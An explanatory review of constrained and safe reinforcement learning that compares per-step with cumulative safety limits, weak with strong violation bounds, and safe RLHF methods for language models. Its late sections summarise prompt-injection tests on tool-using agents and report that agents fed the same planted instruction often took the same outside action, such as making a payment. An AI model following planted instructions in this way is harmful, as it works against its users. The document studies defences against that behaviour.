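Safe Score Matching almost eliminated violations on HalfCheetah but only reduced them on the other tasks. In the navigation task, 93.5% of runs had no violation. Since the mean cost was 1.00, the remaining 6.5% averaged about 15 unsafe steps each. A low average can therefore still include a few bad runs, even though the training objective applies to every step. No shield checks the policy's actions after training, so errors in the learned estimates can lead directly to violations.

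Removing the last violations can also reduce performance. In a task where a drone had to settle at a target, the standard version of Safe Score Matching broke a limit in 2.2% of 500 test runs. With 32 candidate actions instead of 8, the method had no violations in 500 runs, but the drone's average final error rose by 41%. The true violation rate with 32 candidates could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

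Two of the five HalfCheetah policies trained with RAC, a per-step method, broke the speed limit at almost every step because the learned multiplier had fallen to about zero. RAC's average cost was far above that of both cumulative methods.

### When the measure favours one side

Comparing costs in the speed-limit tasks favours the per-step methods, because they aimed for no violations, while the cumulative methods, CAL and ALGD, only had to stay within a budget of 25. Even if a per-step method had a lower cost than ALGD's 6.5 on Swimmer, a cumulative method with a smaller budget might have matched it. On HalfCheetah, however, both cumulative methods exceeded their budget.

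Other differences make the comparison less direct. RESPO trained for ten million steps and the other methods for one million. After one million, RESPO's reward on HalfCheetah was only 447. For these two tasks, Li and colleagues also changed how Safe Score Matching trains its diffusion policy. On HalfCheetah they replaced every positive safety reading with 0.5, so the method learned whether a violation would occur but not how large it would be.

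The flight tests use a measure that suits per-step methods. Each method predicts which starting states are safe, and a prediction counts as correct only if the policy stays within the limits at every step. CAL, which limits only expected cost, wrongly accepted more unsafe starting states than any other method in all three tasks. But Safe Score Matching was not always the best. When a drone had to follow a circle close to its altitude limits, RESPO identified more states as safe than Safe Score Matching did and was right more often.

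Excluding methods with a mean cost above 25 and ranking the rest by reward has the opposite bias. By that rule, RAC is the best method on Swimmer, with a reward of 75 and a mean cost of 14.5. But the standard deviation of its cost is 28.4, so at least one of the five trained policies must have exceeded the budget.

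## Learning on a live system, where violations during training count

In a simulator, a robot can cross hazard zones thousands of times while it learns, and only the finished policy matters. BCOOLER learned while it cooled occupied buildings. On a live system like this, people suffer the consequences of every mistake the learner makes during training. Theorists therefore also study the total violation during training.

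### Within budget on average, over it in half the episodes

Suppose a learner changes its policy after every episode, and the expected cost is alternately 0.2 above the budget and 0.2 below it. Over an even number of episodes $K$, these differences add up to zero, so the learner meets its constraint exactly on average. But it breaks the constraint in half the episodes, and the excesses alone add up to $0.2\times K/2=0.1K$, or 100 after 1,000 episodes.

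Let $x_k$ be the expected total cost of the policy in episode $k$ minus the budget. The two ways of adding up are

$$\text{weak violation}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}x_k\qquad\text{strong violation}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\{x_k,0\}$$

Weak violation lets episodes under the budget offset episodes over it. Strong violation prevents this by counting only the excess over the budget, a fix that also works for language models. It still uses each policy's expected cost, so it can miss single runs that exceed the budget. Regret, the reward the learner loses compared with the best safe policy, also has a weak and a strong version. Weak regret can be negative because an unsafe policy may earn more than the best safe one.

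### Why a multiplier keeps overshooting

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) drew this distinction and analysed two families of learning algorithms. One solves a linear program before each episode to choose how often to take each action in each state, maximising reward while keeping the estimated cost within the budget. Where a cost is uncertain, the algorithm assumes the lowest plausible value, so a policy can exceed the budget only by about as much as the estimates are wrong.

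After $k$ episodes, that error is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$. Adding $1/\sqrt{k}$ over $K$ episodes gives about $2\sqrt{K}$, so strong violation grows like $\sqrt{K}$. As in Yu and colleagues' guarantee, the average violation therefore shrinks as training goes on. (This and the other growth rates below leave out constants and logarithmic factors.)

The other family uses Lagrange multipliers, which need much less computation. Efroni and colleagues proved $\sqrt{K}$ growth for these too, but only for weak violation. The two policies from the example show why the result is limited to weak violation. Suppose the one that exceeds the budget earns 1 more reward. Their costs differ by 0.4, so they are equally attractive when the multiplier is $1/0.4=2.5$. While the multiplier is below 2.5, the learner picks the policy that exceeds the budget, and the multiplier rises. Once it passes 2.5,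 the learner switches to the cautious policy, and the multiplier falls. The learner can alternate between the two forever without settling on a mixture that meets the budget.

### Removing the cancellation

Efroni and colleagues left open whether multiplier methods could limit strong violation. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) partly answered this question by adding a squared penalty, as Zhang and colleagues later did for multiplier networks. Each further unit of excess then adds a larger penalty than the one before. In the example, with the multiplier at 2.5, the best choice becomes an equal mixture of the two policies, which has no expected excess.

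This method limits strong violation and strong regret to $\sqrt{K}$ growth, but the learner must be given a policy known to be strictly safe, along with that policy's slack, the gap between its expected cost and the budget. The learner first runs this policy to gather data, and halving the slack can make this initial period four times as long. For a race car, the starting policy could drive very slowly and stay well within the track.

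*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for a known safe policy. Its method damps the oscillation by rewarding the policy for some randomness and continually pulling the multiplier towards zero. However, the guarantee is much weaker, allowing total violation to grow as $K^{0.93}$. Training for 100 times as long allows 72 times as much violation, so the allowed average per episode falls by only 28%.

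Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) recovered $\sqrt{K}$ growth with an efficient method in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*. Their multiplier is zero if the latest policy appears to be within the budget and a fixed high value otherwise.

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, went further by tightening the budget at the start of training and relaxing it as the estimates improve. Strong violation doesn't let a generous margin in one episode offset an error in another, as weak violation does, so they make the margin shrink no faster than the likely error. Total violation then hardly grows with the length of training, but regret grows like $K^{5/6}$, where $K$ is the number of episodes, so training for 100 times as many episodes leads to about 46 times as much regret.

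| Method | What the learner must know in advance | Growth of strong violation | Growth of strong regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, Efroni and colleagues | Nothing, if some safe policy exists | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$ |
| Squared penalty, Müller and colleagues (2023) | A strictly safe policy and its slack | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$ |
| Damped multiplier, Müller and colleagues (2024) | The slack of a safe policy, but not the policy | $K^{0.93}$ | $K^{0.93}$ |
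| Two-valued multiplier, Stradi and colleagues | The slack of the safest policy, but not the policy | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$ |
| Shrinking margin, Zuo, Wang and He | The slack of a safe policy, but not the policy | Nearly constant | $K^{5/6}$ |

A limit on strong violation also limits how many episodes can exceed the budget by a given amount. If the total strong violation over $K$ episodes is at most $V$, at most $V/0.1$ episodes can exceed the budget by 0.1 or more. Suppose a designer wants to guarantee that at most 10% of episodes do so. This takes 10,000 episodes if $V$ is exactly $\sqrt{K}$, but about $4\times10^{28}$, more than any system will run, if $V$ is $K^{0.93}$.

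In practice, damping works better than this guarantee suggests. Müller and colleagues (2024) tested it on a small random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which reward and safety conflicted. The ordinary multiplier method kept breaking the constraint throughout the run. Larger learning steps made it oscillate faster, but changing the step size did not make the swings smaller. The damped version's oscillations died down. The ordinary method scored better on weak violation, however, so a designer who looked only at that measure would have picked the less safe learner. Müller and colleagues chose the settings by trial, because the settings in their proof would have taken many more episodes to show a benefit.

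Even a strong guarantee does not cover the last policy. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) points out that the guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all of training. The final policy could be an exception, which matters if people deploy it after training. The 2024 method of Müller and colleagues and the method of Zuo, Wang and He both come with proofs that the latest policy itself approaches the best safe one.

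### The price of removing the last small violation

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, calculated how many training episodes it takes to produce a good policy under two standards. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy's expected cost may exceed the budget by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Under strict feasibility, it may not exceed the budget at all. In both cases, its reward must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the numbers of episodes grow like

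$$\text{relaxed: }\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\qquad\qquad\text{strict: }\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

where $\zeta$ is the slack of the safest policy. The relaxed number matches the known minimum for learning with no constraint at all, so a constraint adds almost nothing to the difficulty if small violations are acceptable.

The strict standard takes $H^2/\zeta^2$ times as many episodes. With 100 steps per episode, that is 100 times as many if the safest policy stays 10 below the budget, and 10,000 times as many if it stays only 1 below. To be sure of no violation, the learner must aim for a total slightly below the budget, by a margin $\Delta$. It can do this by mixing the best policy with the safest one, giving the safest a share of $\Delta/\zeta$. If each step earns a reward of at most 1, this loses at most $H\Delta/\zeta$ in reward. To keep that loss within $\varepsilon$, the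 margin can be at most $\varepsilon\zeta/H$, and estimating cost that precisely takes $H^2/\zeta^2$ times as much data as estimating it to within $\varepsilon$.

Both results describe the policy at the end of training. During training, Liu, Li and Yang limit only the signed total, so a learner can satisfy "strict" feasibility even if it exceeded the budget in half its episodes.

### What a learner must know to be safe from the start

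None of these methods guarantees that every episode is safe, and no method could without further knowledge. Suppose a machine has one safe button and one unsafe button, and the learner can't tell them apart. Whatever rule the learner uses for its first press, some arrangement of the buttons makes it pick the unsafe one at least half the time.

For a cumulative constraint, one known safe policy can be enough to avoid violations during training. The method in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) runs this policy whenever its estimates are too uncertain to confirm that another policy is within the budget. With high probability, it keeps expected cost within the budget in every episode, and regret over $K$ episodes grows only like $\sqrt{K}$. The number of episodes that use the safe policy grows only logarithmically.

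Per-step constraints usually require more assumptions. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a common one, that the learner knows one safe action in every state. The learner then expands the set of safe actions from there. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.6, and the known safe action costs 0.4. Suppose also that cost changes linearly between actions, as it might between two heater settings. A setting one third of the way from the safe setting to an untested one then costs at most $0.4+0.6/3=0.6$, so the learner can safely try it. If it measures a cost of 0.5 there, the untested setting must cost 0.7, which is over the limit, but the learner can safely go up to two thirds of the way. If the readings are noisy, the learner has to repeat the measurement before it moves on.

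This procedure treats each step separately, which works only if every state has a safe action. In *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) study the harder case, where an action that meets the limit can lead to a state with no safe action. The learner must therefore work backwards from the last step and mark an action as safe only if it meets the limit and every state that could follow has a safe action. This is the feasible set from the driving examples, which the learner now has to discover while staying inside it.

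Random transitions make it much harder to learn which actions are safe. If each action always leads to the same state, one try shows where it goes. But if an action leads to a state with no safe continuation with probability 1 in 1,000, a learner that takes it 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing that state. Under a cumulative limit on expected cost, this rare event may hardly matter, since at a cost of 1 it adds only 0.001 to the expected total each time the learner takes the action, but a per-step limit that must hold with certainty rules the action out.

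Shi and colleagues assume that the learner is given the set of states that can follow each action, but not their probabilities. Without this information, a learner that wrongly treats a dangerous state as possible would avoid the action forever, and if that action was the best one, regret would grow in proportion to the length of training. A learner that wrongly rules out the dangerous state would eventually end up there. The learner also needs a starting set of transitions known to be safe, along with their costs, to get through the first episode. Given all this information, and some assumptions about how costs and transitions vary, their algorithm is safe at every step with high probability, and its regret grows like $\sqrt{K}$.

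### Learning per-step limits by breaking them

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, Wei, Liu and Ying (2023) drop the assumption that some safe actions are known, and they accept some violations. They measure total violation by adding up the amount over the limit at every step of every episode. Their learner tries doubtful actions early, finds out which are unsafe, and then avoids them. The penalty weight on violations never falls, whereas an ordinary multiplier would fall after safe steps. Total violation grows like $\sqrt{K}$, and they prove that no algorithm can guarantee slower growth in the worst case.

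Early exploration reduces total violations but concentrates the harm at the start of training. In a medical setting, the first patients would bear most of the risk.

Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, assume only that some safe policy exists from the starting state. This is weaker than the assumption in Wei and colleagues, who require every state to have a safe action but don't require the learner to know which one it is. Violation again grows like $\sqrt{K}$ at worst, but only like a power of the logarithm of $K$ if every action that breaks the limit does so by at least some fixed gap.

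Suppose that detecting an excess of size $g$ takes about $1/g^2$ tries. An action that is 0.1 over the limit then takes about 100 tries to detect and causes a total excess of 10. An action that is 0.01 over takes about 10,000 tries and causes a total excess of 100. Over $K$ tries, the worst case is an excess of about $1/\sqrt{K}$, which the learner can barely detect in that time and which adds up to about $\sqrt{K}$. The largest total therefore comes from many tiny violations, which may be harmless if damage starts only well above the limit.

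These two results also limit only the mean cost of each action in each state, so an occasional high cost may not count as a violation. A designer who cares about the worst reading must define the cost so that its mean reflects that danger.

### Are per-step constraints easier or harder?

Two surveys disagree about which type of constraint is harder to handle. Wachi and colleagues write that instantaneous constraints are "easier to handle than cumulative ones both theoretically and empirically". Kushwaha and colleagues call them "significantly harder to handle", because the policy must stay safe at every step whatever random events occur.

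Wachi and colleagues base their view partly on the remaining-budget conversion, which turns a cumulative constraint into a per-step one with a changing limit. But that conversion makes the cumulative problem a special case of the per-step problem, and a general problem cannot be easier than its special cases. A better argument for their view is that a per-step limit lets a program judge each action immediately, whereas a total over 1,000 steps does not show which action caused a violation. This helps if the program can predict whether an action will exceed the limit and always has a safe alternative.

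Kushwaha and colleagues are right when the learner doesn't already know which actions are safe. Their examples include both situations. A program can cap a motor's torque or a drug's dose directly, but the distance between two cars and the pressure in a chemical reactor also depend on what happens after the action. Kushwaha and colleagues note that designers often enforce per-step limits from outside the learner, for example with a shield. This makes learning easier only because someone else has already worked out which actions are safe.

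If some violations are acceptable, both kinds of constraint have guarantees of $\sqrt{K}$ growth that don't require a known safe policy. The guarantees differ when the designer wants no violations.

| What the learner knows in advance | Cumulative constraint | Per-step constraint with random transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Only that a safe policy exists | Strong violation grows like $\sqrt{K}$ | Total excess over all steps grows like $\sqrt{K}$ |
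| One safe policy with some slack | No violation in any episode, and regret grows like $\sqrt{K}$ | No violation if the learner keeps to that policy, but regret can grow like $K$ |
| A safe policy, its costs at each step and every state that can follow each action | No further knowledge needed | No violation at any step, and regret grows like $\sqrt{K}$ |

A constraint can also speed up learning by ruling out options the learner would otherwise have to explore. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues show that removing unsafe actions can also remove random branches, which makes the rewards of the remaining policies easier to estimate. In *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Schiffer and Janson (2025) found a related effect in a system with a single continuous state that had to stay within a safe region. When the limits of that region affected the best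 controller, the learner improved faster than it would have without a constraint.

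## Language models, where safe answers can offset harmful ones

The usual safety constraint for language models lets a harmless answer to one user offset a harmful answer to another, much as training episodes under the limit can offset episodes over it.

### One score for help, another for harm

A language model writes text in response to a prompt, such as a user's question. Developers often train it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers, and developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy, the prompt is the state, and the answer is the action.

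A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. For example, a model that refuses every request is harmless but useless. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked people to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmfulness, and to label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then trained a reward model $R(x,y)$ to score how helpful answer $y$ is for prompt $x$, and a cost model $C(x,y)$ to score how harmful it is. The cost is meant to be positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

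Dai and colleagues began with a limit on every answer, $C(x,y)\le 0$. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for everything a model might write, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[C(x,y)\right]+d\le 0$$

A larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. Training uses a Lagrange multiplier to maximise the average reward under this limit. Human evaluators judged Alpaca-7B, a small language model, more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of training with this method.

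The average is over prompts and answers, not over time. The language model writes each answer word by word, but the cost model scores the finished text, so each answer is a complete run with a single cost. In a building, a cool hour can make up for a warm one because both affect the same room, but a safe answer to one person does not help another person who gets a harmful one.

### What a negative cost pays for

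Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the problem of safe answers offsetting harmful ones "safety compensation". In their example, a model gives two answers with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model passes even though the second answer is harmful.

The size of the credit is a poor measure of safety. In Dai and colleagues' cost model, an answer with cost $C$ is harmful with a probability of roughly $1/(1+e^{-C})$, which is 0.7% at a cost of −5 and 0.005% at −10. Both answers are almost certainly safe, yet the second can offset twice as much harm. While the multiplier is above zero, training also rewards lowering the cost of answers that were already safe, which can make them needlessly restrictive.

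Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the remedy that Peng and colleagues propose, counts only positive costs. It looks for a policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)-\lambda\max\{C(x,y),0\}\right]$$

where $\lambda$ is a penalty weight. (This and the later formulas leave out a term that keeps the model close to its starting point.) The costs in the example become 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5, so the harmful answer now counts in full. As with any zero budget on costs that are never negative, the average can be zero only if every answer is safe.

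If an answer is safe, training uses only its helpfulness. If it is harmful, training weights helpfulness by $1/(1+\lambda)$ and cost by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, or one fifth and four fifths when $\lambda$ is 4. After each batch of answers, $\lambda$ rises in proportion to the average positive cost. It never falls, but it has an upper limit.

Peng and colleagues first tried this on a model that already met the average limit even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make the model safer, as expected when the limit is already met with room to spare, but training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

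### Results on two small models

The main experiments used Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B. The experiments also included SACPO, a method that trains directly on people's comparisons, one goal at a time, and likewise limits average harm. The table shows how much the helpfulness score changed from that of the starting model.

| Starting model | Training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe answers, according to the cost model | Safe answers, according to GPT-4 |
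|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
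| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

On Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF had an average cost well below zero, yet the cost model rated 23% of its answers unsafe. RePO reduced the unsafe share to 9%, and on Alpaca-7B from 9% to 4%, while keeping or slightly improving helpfulness. On Llama 3.2-3B, SACPO produced the most helpful answers but exceeded even the average limit.

RePO had a lower average cost than Safe RLHF on both models, so removing compensation may not explain its whole advantage. The comparison does not include Safe RLHF with a stricter average limit, which might have closed some of the gap. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues also compared RePO with published versions of the other two models, whose training may have differed in other ways.

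RePO's training used the same cost model that graded its answers, which could inflate the result. GPT-4, a separate judge, also ranked RePO first but rated only about 70% of its answers safe. GPT-4 judged a partly different set of prompts, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

### Why harmful answers remain

RePO is equivalent to a limit on every answer only if the penalty weight can grow without bound. With a weight of 4, an answer with a cost of 0.5 loses 2 points, so training still favours it over a safe answer if its helpfulness score is more than 2 points higher. A language model also normally gives some probability to almost any sequence of words, so training can make a harmful answer rare but not impossible.

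A check before the user sees the answer could go further. For example, a program could generate ten answers, discard every one with a positive cost, and refuse the request if none remained. A car too close to an obstacle has no safe action left, but a language model can nearly always refuse. (Refusing can still do harm, for instance if the user needs urgent medical advice.)

Both approaches depend on the harm score, which can be badly wrong. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks how a character in a book could pick a lock. The Safe RLHF cost model rated the answer unsafe, although it mentioned only that this takes a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. Pandit and colleagues attribute the error to the model's sensitivity to certain words and the way it learns from comparisons. Five safe answers provide five labels but ten pairwise comparisons,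 and training the model to rank them can push the least safe answer's score above zero, which marks it as unsafe.

Human experts then checked the scores for 1,000 answers. The Safe RLHF cost model classified 230 as safe, and the experts agreed on 217 of them. A new cost model, trained on safe and unsafe labels instead of comparisons, classified 898 as safe, and the experts agreed on 842. The old model had therefore misclassified at least 625 safe answers as unsafe.

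About 6% of the answers that each cost model approved were unsafe. On similar prompts, a language model could satisfy a per-answer limit perfectly and still give a harmful answer about one time in 16. False alarms also matter more under a per-answer limit, because it penalises every safe answer mistakenly given a cost of 1 and pushes the model towards refusing. Under an average limit, such an answer needs only a small offset from other answers.

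### Stronger limits that still allow some compensation

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 strengthen the average limit without requiring every answer to be safe.

| Method | What it aims to ensure | Can safe answers offset harmful ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Average harm is within the limit | Yes |
| Fixed penalty | Average harm exceeds the limit only slightly, if at all | Yes |
| High-confidence test | Average harm is within the limit, with a stated confidence | Yes |
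| Limit on the whole distribution | The model is less harmful than a reference model, from its mildest answers to its worst | Yes, in the form used for training |
| RePO | No answer is harmful | No |

Pandit and colleagues use a fixed penalty weight instead of a Lagrange multiplier. Their training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\max\{\mathbb{E}[C]-d,\,0\}$$

where $d$ is now the limit on average cost. This looks like RePO's formula, but it takes the average before removing negative values. Their costs lie between 0 and 1. If the limit were 0.5, two answers with costs of 0.05 and 0.9 would incur no penalty, because their average is 0.475.

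The fixed weight guarantees that the best policy under this formula exceeds the limit by only a small amount. That policy must score at least as well as the best policy within the limit, so its penalty cannot be larger than the extra reward it gains. If rewards lie between 0 and 10, a weight of 100 keeps the excess to at most 0.1. The published theorem also allows rewards between −10 and 10, but the extra reward can then be as much as 20, so the same guarantee needs a weight of 200. In practice, Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate weight by trial and error, and training may not find the best policy.

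Human judges preferred the answers from Pandit and colleagues' model to those from Safe RLHF for harmlessness in 677 of 1,172 comparisons, with 455 losses and 40 ties. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, the new cost model rated 106 of their model's answers as safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. Because Pandit and colleagues changed both the cost model and the penalty, these results do not show how much the penalty contributed.

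A different weakness of Safe RLHF is that the average cost measured on a sample of prompts may be too low by chance. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore test the finished model on prompts they kept out of training. With a limit of zero, the model passes only if

$$\bar{C}+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}\le 0$$

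where $\bar{C}$ is the average cost over $m$ test prompts, $s$ is the standard deviation, and $t$ depends on the required confidence. If the model fails, the method returns "no solution found".

At 90% confidence, the method has at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose true average cost is over the limit. This assumes that prompts in real use resemble the test prompts, which may not be true once people look for weaknesses. The method also doesn't limit how much costs vary from answer to answer. With 4,000 test prompts and a standard deviation of 8, a model with an average cost of −0.2 would pass, but if its costs followed a bell curve, 49% of its answers would be harmful.

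Chittepu and colleagues ran the method 30 times at this confidence level, and it never returned a model that broke the average limit. With 95% confidence, its failure rate is therefore no higher than about 9.5%. They also tested several stricter limits once each. The Safe RLHF model failed when the limit on average cost was −9 and when it was −12, while theirs passed. GPT-4 judged their Llama 3.2-3B model less harmful than the Safe RLHF one on 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 29.

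*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) limits the whole distribution of harm. When each model's answers are sorted from least to most harmful, the new model's cost must be no higher than the reference model's at every rank. This condition, called first-order stochastic dominance, means the new model is no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given level of harm. But the standard is only relative. The reference model in the experiments gave safe answers just 55% of the time, so dominance alone would permit 45% of answers to be unsafe.

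Training uses a looser condition. It averages the improvement across all ranks, counting any rank that got worse as zero, and requires an average of at least 10. Suppose the reference model has costs of −1 and 1, each half the time, and the new model has costs of −21 and 5. The safe half improved by 20 and the harmful half counts as zero, so the average is 10 and the new model passes, although its harmful answers became worse. Chittepu and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if no rank gets worse, and report that such deterioration usually shrinks towards zero during training.

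They also tried weighting the ranks differently, for example by counting only the most harmful answers. To make the comparison fair, they set Safe RLHF's average limit to −10. The cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's answers safe, compared with 88–97% for seven versions of the new method. The version that counted only the worst answers reached 97%, but it was less helpful than Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, five of the seven versions won more comparisons with Safe RLHF than they lost, and the other two narrowly lost.

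Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) still use the plain average limit in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, applying it without retraining the language model. They choose a penalty weight using a small set of prompts. For each new prompt, they generate several answers and pick the one with the highest reward after subtracting the weighted penalty for harm. This method, which they call a soft constraint, can select a harmful answer over a harmless one if the harmful answer is sufficiently more helpful.

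### One budget for a whole task

Language models increasingly work as agents that use tools to send emails, run code or buy things over many steps. Any harm they do adds up over time, so designers again have to choose between limiting the harm at each step and limiting the total.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives each task a single safety budget and checks every step against what remains. Before each step, the system samples several possible results of the proposed action, scores the risk of each, and takes a weighted average of the worst ones. Suppose 8 units of the budget remain, and an action would use 1 unit in 19 cases out of 20 and 30 units in the other. The average is 2.45 units, which fits the budget, but the worst 5% of results would use 30, so the system rejects the action. It then tries other actions, and after several failures it gives a safe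 standard response and stops.

Pan and colleagues tested this against prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions for the agent into a request or a tool's output.

| Version, average over four language models | Attacks through the request that succeeded | Attacks through tool results that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 49% |
| Full system | 45% | 30% |
| Ordinary average instead of the worst results | 79% | 47% |
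| No shared budget | 86% | 55% |

Focusing on the worst results clearly mattered. The last row is less informative. Without the budget, nothing in the system can reject a step, so the row does not show whether a shared budget is better than a separate limit on each step.

A closer comparison is with GuardAgent, which uses a second agent to check actions one at a time. In another test with GPT-5.2, attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against either defence, but the agent's task score was 76% with the shared budget and 50% with GuardAgent. In this test, the agent was therefore more useful with the shared budget and about as safe. The budget may not explain the whole difference, because the two systems also judge risk differently.

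For robots that follow spoken or written instructions, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that a limit on expected total cost reduced safety costs without reducing task success, but it warns that such a limit cannot certify any single action. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) instead presents a method that tracks the remaining budget and considers whether the robot can still finish its task safely after each action. The method's guarantee covers each decision but not a whole run, because small errors could add up.

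### Actions that cannot be undone

A limit on each action can fail to control the total when many agents act together. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents working for one company. Each could place orders of up to \$50,000, and the company could tolerate a total exposure of \$250,000 a day. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy at once, every order met its own limit, but total exposure averaged 2.4 times what the company could tolerate. With 1,000 agents, it reached 48 times that amount.

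One proposal is a shared budget that charges each action for the loss likely to remain after any refund or repair. A draft order that an agent can cancel uses almost none of the budget. A completed order in the simulation loses 25% of its value on average, but the budget charges 52%, a loss that only one order in 20 exceeds, so a \$10,000 order uses \$5,200. With correct charges, this budget kept exposure within the limit in all 300 runs. On a mix of refundable and final orders, it also allowed 1.8 times as much spending as a cap on the orders' full value.

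Stopping the agents after losses appeared worked less well. With a short delay in detecting the losses, exposure reached 2.2 times the limit because the agents had already placed the orders. Waiting for the outcome before intervening is reasonable only when the action is reversible.

Even so, not every irreversible action needs an absolute ban. The company can absorb the loss from one bad order but not from fifty, so it makes sense to cap each order and set a budget for the total. Later caution should not offset a bad order, because it does not recover the money. If a single action would be intolerable, such as deleting the only copy of a hospital's records, the limit has to apply to that action. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models similarly sets firm rules for a few high-stakes cases and relies on judgement elsewhere.

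A practical drawback of the shared budget was that even routine orders had to wait for it to be renewed once the agents had used it up. The budget allowed all routine orders before the price alert but only 14% of the orders the alert triggered.

The budget is also only as reliable as the amounts charged to it. Charging half the correct amount led to excessive exposure in 32% of runs, and this rose to 77% when attackers passed off final payments as refundable. Charges that are correct for separate orders can be too low when many orders go wrong together. In one test, the price alert cut the average recoverable share of the company's money from 75% to 25%, and exposure exceeded the limit in 59% of runs while the budget still appeared to have room.

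Agents that encounter the same planted instruction tend to act alike, even when they are working on different tasks. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined records of such agents and found that, on average, 84% took the same outside action, such as sending a message or making a payment.
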